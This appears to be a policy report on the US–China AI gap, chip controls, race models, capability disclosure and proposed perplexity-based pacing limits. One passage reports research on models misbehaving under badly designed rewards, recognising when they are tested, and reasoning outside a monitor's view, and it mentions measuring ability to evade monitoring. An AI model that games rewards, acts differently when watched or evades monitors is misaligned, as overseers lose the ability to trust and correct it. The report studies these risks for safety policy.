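Yao, who used to work at OpenAI, thought China put too much weight on leaderboards. He gave the example of Claude, which might not rank first but which everyone knew was among the most useful models. Chinese developers, or a government, that judged progress by rankings could therefore think China's companies were closer to the leaders than they were.

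Most claims that the gap is small come from people with something to sell or promote. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports Chi Zhang's estimate of a little over three months, slightly less than most careful estimates. The German broadcaster DW reported the state media claim and found several experts who broadly agreed, although it noted that American models kept some advantages. The Chinese security company 360 went further and called its new bug-finding tool comparable to Mythos. The blogger thezvi, in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, saw no reason to believe the company.

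Chen's article is the closest source here to an official assessment. He named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that make it markedly easier to find software flaws and develop malware, but he gave no example of an attack, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). The article does not show how large he believes the gap to be, because a minister can consider a foreign model dangerous without thinking that his country is far behind.

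Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article's sources are anonymous, so their motives are unknown.

Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases would increase the lag, but by less than double. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the American frontier at release, roughly where scaling01 put Kimi K3. The lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. With six months between releases, it rises from five months to 11 and averages eight. With a year between releases, it rises to 17 and averages 11. The increase would be larger if a shortage of compute also made each model weaker, and smaller for China as a whole if other Chinese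 companies released good models in between.

The Business Times also reported that Zhipu had missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One source partly blamed American safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Zhipu had relied on the outputs of American models, but foreign obstruction is also a convenient excuse for a late product.

### Can the two sides' mistakes reinforce each other?

Chinese companies hide some of their chips, so Washington may overestimate or underestimate China's compute. It then bases policy on the wrong figure, and Beijing may treat that policy as evidence about the gap. If Beijing reacts with more secrecy, Washington's next estimate will be worse.

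Good evidence supports the first step, since public estimates of smuggled and rented chips vary widely. Some of the hiding could be government strategy. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China will conceal both strengths and weaknesses, perhaps by placing AI clusters at aluminium smelters, where their electricity use would not stand out. On this view, the United States might discover major advances one or two years late. The paper works out what a Chinese planner might do, but offers no evidence that anyone has done it.

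It also suggests that China's target of 300 exaflops by 2025 may have been set deceptively low to avoid alarming Washington. The official total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaflops, more than five times the target. The two figures may count different things, but a government that wanted its compute to look small would have had little reason to publish the higher one.

Hidden chips have clearly affected American policy. Smuggling is a main reason for the Chip Security Act, and chip rental is a main reason for the November rule. It is harder to show that Washington acted on a mistaken estimate of China's chip total. Its sharpest reaction in 2026 was to Kimi K3, a model that anyone could test. DW reported that President Trump threatened to block US access to Chinese AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions if Chinese developers had stolen American intellectual property, according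 to a Bloomberg story retold in InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026).

The same story quotes Trump saying he did not want to restrict American AI companies so much that the United States suddenly fell into second place. The belief that a rival is close can therefore weaken the case for rules at home as well as strengthen the case for controls on China.

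It is less certain how Beijing interprets such moves. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, writes that political analysts there follow the same blogs, papers and social media as their American counterparts but look for a coordinated plot against China. She thinks they often miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs and how much Americans disagree with each other. In September the Chinese Foreign Ministry hit back at a call by Anthropic's chief executive for Washington to curb Chinese AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Officials therefore follow what American developers say, but they may not use it to estimate the gap.

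Chinese analysts would have trouble judging from tighter American controls how far behind China is, because the controls could mean either that Washington fears China is catching up or that it has something extraordinary to protect. Suppose an analyst in Beijing sees a 50% chance that an American company has a secret model far beyond anything released. If the analyst thinks Washington is 80% likely to tighten controls if the model exists and 70% likely if it doesn't, news of tighter controls should raise the estimate only to about 53%. A more suspicious analyst, who also starts at 50% but thinks Washington is only 20% likely to tighten controls if there is no such model, should raise the estimate to 80%.

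The first analyst is probably closer to the truth. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy inconsistent, with the president relaxing some controls while Congress tried to tighten them. Policy that changes for domestic reasons is a poor guide to what American companies have built.

Some of Beijing's reactions would make its own companies harder to observe. In July, officials met Alibaba and ByteDance about locking down access to their most advanced models, according to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026). If the government went ahead, foreign testers would lose their best evidence about Chinese AI. American restrictions also give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip development, experts told AFP in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Outsiders find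 Chinese-made chips harder to count than legal imports. The loop is therefore plausible, but its middle step, in which American policy leads Beijing to revise its estimate of the gap, is conjecture.

### What might China do if it thinks the gap is small, large or growing?

A government that thinks the gap is small might spend heavily to overtake its rival and refuse any agreement that would keep it behind. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and Everlyn and colleagues note that all three spent more cash than they brought in. But a company that feared falling far behind might spend just as much, so we can't tell from these figures how large anyone believes the gap is.

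If the gap looks large, China could compete on something other than model capability. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on wide adoption and AI in physical systems. China's bet is what we would expect from a trailing state that doubts it can build the most capable models, but it also suits a country with a huge manufacturing industry.

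A large gap could also make an agreement more attractive. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials privately worried about a model they could not get. According to InternetUA, Beijing wanted a "mutually beneficial" approach to AI talks before President Xi's planned visit to the United States in September. Officials were also drafting possible sanctions in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. Preparing for both cooperation and conflict is sensible for a government that is unsure how far behind it is.

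The most dangerous belief may be that the gap is growing, because Beijing would then expect waiting to worsen China's position. It would have reason to push harder to make chips, copy American models and spy, and Chinese developers might cut safety tests to release models sooner. There is evidence of efforts to make more chips and copy American models, but both began well before 2026 and would make sense whatever Beijing believed about the gap. The claim that this belief would lead developers to cut safety tests is conjecture.

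In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether a laggard gambles depends on its enmity as well as the gap. Some Chinese researchers are very hostile to American developers. In September a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race", since other companies would carry on without him. Zhang found overwhelming support for his post in Chinese technology forums. In the race models, this level of hostility would be close to e = 1, but one researcher and his online supporters do not decide how much testing DeepSeek does, let alone what the Chinese government does.

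Catching up could also make a laggard more careful. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a fictional scenario in which Zhipu postpones the launch of a new model, discovers how dangerous it is and proposes a restricted release to the authorities. The scenario illustrates an incentive that most race models leave out. A company that fears punishment from its own government may hold back a dangerous model even if it believes it is behind.

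## Should rivals in AI reveal or conceal what they can do?

AI developers and governments have strong reasons to show that they are keeping to agreed limits, and weaker reasons to publish exactly how capable their best models are. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published capability figures before they had agreed on any limits.

### The case for disclosure

A company can match a rival's restraint only if it knows the rival is holding back. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". If OpenAI had kept the pause secret, other developers would have had no reason to slow down in response. Similarly, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep to a safe pace because each knows that the other would notice if it sped up.

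Disclosure can also end a false alarm. Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, points out that the experts who estimate a secretive rival's strength often work for companies or agencies that gain from alarming estimates. The rival may also have reasons to exaggerate, as Khrushchev did. A leader that wrongly thinks it is about to be overtaken may then cut safety tests that it had time to finish.

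The public also has an interest in what AI developers disclose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues that people need more information while the world considers slowing AI development. Legislators can hardly make that decision if they don't know the strongest models exist.

### The case for secrecy

The main argument for secrecy comes from the race models, in which two strong developers that learn they are nearly level may drop precautions they would have kept if they had not known.

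Information about capabilities can also help a rival catch up. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even a score alone can help a competitor. OpenAI has published the score at which its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics and the range in which it expects the next transformative abilities, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A rival could use these figures to persuade investors to pay for a bigger training run.

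Disclosure is also irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a figure secret can still publish it later. This favours waiting when the effects of disclosure are unclear, unless a rival is about to make an expensive decision based on a false belief.

### What would they disclose?

These arguments apply differently to different kinds of information.

| What a developer discloses | Main benefit | Main danger |
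|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Corrects large errors about a rival's resources | Rivals may mistake a gap in compute for a gap in capability |
| Capability of its best model | Ends false alarms about who is ahead | Close rivals may cut safety to win |
| Safety practices | Rivals can copy good methods and match restraint | A laggard learns how much it must cut to get in front |
| Compliance with an agreed limit | Each side can keep to the limit without guessing | Small, if the inspector reveals nothing else |

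The danger in the third row comes from the 2013 model, in which the laggard overtakes the leader by setting its safety just low enough to beat the leader's score. A developer that announces six months of testing tells its rivals how long they have to overtake it. But it could share its testing methods without its timetable, and methods that make testing faster reduce the temptation to skip it.

Compliance with a limit is the safest thing to disclose because it can be reported as a yes or no. An inspector could confirm that a model is below the limit without revealing how far below. METR's work at Anthropic shows that something like this is possible. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk while most of the evidence stayed private, but everyone else has to trust METR.

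### What the superpowers agreed in 1972

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had been photographing each other's missile sites from space for about a decade. On 26 May that year they signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side would check the other with its own "national technical means", a phrase that covered satellites, radar and listening posts. Both sides promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide weapons in ways that would make checking harder. They could carry on with their usual construction practices, including building weapons indoors. A joint commission dealt with anything that looked suspicious.

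The two governments limited what they could count. They could count silos by satellite, so the agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It did not limit the number of warheads inside each missile, which satellites could not show. The United States was already putting three warheads on some of its missiles and the Soviet Union followed, so the number of warheads kept rising while the number of launchers stayed fixed.

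### Could this work for data centres?

The promise not to conceal would be the easiest part to copy. Two states could agree not to disguise data centres as other buildings, cover their cooling equipment or interfere with satellites. They would not have to let anyone in, and estimates like those in Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger would become more reliable. If each side also truthfully declared which chips it had installed, much of the remaining uncertainty about a site like Horinger would disappear.

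Unlike a missile silo, which has only one use, a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a new model without any change that a satellite would notice. An agreement would therefore have to cover how developers use their chips. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the compute that companies spend on improving AI. They want a definition of this work that still works if companies relabel their research to avoid the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss some that matters. The simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but then the company could not use its spare compute for safety research.

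Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute. Checking such figures requires access to the company's records. The superpowers accepted far less intrusive checks in 1972, and did not agree to extensive inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its own risk assessors, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Two American companies can accept this more easily than the American and Chinese governments could. Checking the location of chips would be less intrusive, but would not reveal what the chips were doing.

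Training runs may also be too small for outsiders to detect. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's disclosures. At the average speed of DeepSeek's chips when training V3, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 34,000 chips for 100 days and need a large data centre. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 3,400 chips for the same period, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

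Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and later training. So a limit on a company's total compute for research makes more sense than a limit on each run. Better algorithms could weaken such a limit, much as putting extra warheads on each missile weakened the limit on launchers.

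### A yardstick for capability

Developers could avoid that problem by agreeing on capability directly, if they had a good way to measure it. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as the measure. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

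Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If the probability is always one quarter, its perplexity is 4. In general:

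perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, where lower is better. OpenAI's loss has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.732 for a model it had not released by November. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Pachocki's proposal has some practical advantages. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, does not hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and can be measured early, after pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

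Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own losses and explaining why he thought loss alone would make a poor limit. The table gives some of the figures reported by 机器之心, with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in the last column.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
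| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The much lower losses in the last two rows do not mean that Anthropic is far ahead. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that scores also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he suggests that at first the useful comparison is between models from the same developer.

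Loss also doesn't measure capabilities gained after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is much more capable because of reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers to take small models and train them harder with reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Among four recent Claude models, the larger ones misbehaved less in automated tests, with scores from 3.19 for the smallest down to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is weak because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Kaplan concedes that better pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read.

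He would keep loss as an early warning and also measure finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

### What happens when close rivals publish?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepts that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan's figures probably reveal more about the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, because his capability index includes both companies' models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 3 points on that index. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so at that pace the lead amounts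 to less than a month of progress. The gap could be smaller, since Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones.

OpenAI can now estimate how its unreleased model compares with Anthropic's best, while Anthropic has no capability score for OpenAI's. If OpenAI finds that the two models are level, the 2013 race model predicts that it will be tempted to cut precautions. But both companies already knew from released models that the race was close, so the new figures should change their behaviour less than going from ignorance to full knowledge does in the race model.

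No obvious rush followed in the first two weeks after Pachocki's essay. On 30 November, eight days after it was published, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. This shows only that publication did not prevent restraint, and two weeks is too short to judge its effect.

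### What a binding agreement would change

The 2013 model can show how much difference a binding agreement might make. The following extension is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose both sides know the capability gap, and an agreement forbids the laggard from cutting its precautions to get in front. An inspector catches it with probability q. It then loses the race and pays a penalty F, measured on the same scale as a safe victory, which is worth 1. The leader can now choose a safety level of:

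s = [gap + qF/(1 − q)]/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a gap of 0.1 and e = 1, the leader's safety level without an agreement is 0.1, so the risk is 90%. If the inspector catches half of all cheating and the penalty is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. If the penalty is zero, inspection makes no difference, because a laggard that would have lost the race anyway is no worse off if it gets caught.

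OpenAI's proposal is incomplete by this standard. Constantin notes that it has no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists Amodei's principles, which include auditing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law could supply the penalty, but an American law would not bind a Chinese developer.

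Without a law, the penalty for cheating could be that the other side starts racing too. That threat requires cheating to be detected quickly. Anthropic had an unreleased model stronger than Fable 5.2 in September but didn't publish its score until December. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a side gains more from cheating the longer the cheating stays hidden, so evaluators who reported within two weeks would strengthen the threat.

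### Can rivals believe the figures?

A developer competing for customers and investors could publish false figures to make its model look strong, but once a limit is in force, the company nearest to it wants its model to look weak. Kaplan points out that this would be easy if the measure were loss. Small changes to the end of pretraining can make the loss worse without harming the finished model, and customers do not pay for a low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

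Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's current figures because they do not have its source code. An evaluator inside the company could run the test, ideally on text the company had not chosen. Even figures reported honestly can be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the recent fall in OpenAI's losses may be partly due to how the company measures them.

Leaders have reasons to deceive. A leader that exaggerates its lead may persuade a laggard to give up, but could also frighten a hostile one into taking drastic risks. A leader that hides its lead can avoid provoking its rival and argue that the race is too close for new safety rules. So a leader's claim deserves more trust when it goes against the leader's interests or when someone else has checked it.

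A leader could also share technology with the laggard instead of publishing a score, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain. This can work even when a promise of money would not be credible, because the shared knowledge lets the laggard resume racing if the leader stops sharing. Using the technology also gives the laggard better evidence of the leader's ability than any published number.

Another weakness of secrecy is that it may not last. Staff change jobs, code leaks, and products reveal what a company can do. METR published its redacted report on 5 November, and a month later Anthropic voluntarily released its loss figures. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the redacted evidence included those figures, though he has no inside information.

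A secret can do more harm if it comes out by accident than if its owner discloses it. Rivals may suddenly learn that they are close, with no agreement ready to restrain them. Many people thought rivals had learned they were close when DeepSeek released R1. A developer that expects its secret to leak within months might therefore do better to reveal it earlier and offer inspections and a limit at the same time. Pachocki did part of this when he published OpenAI's losses alongside a call for common limits, and Anthropic published its own 12 days later.
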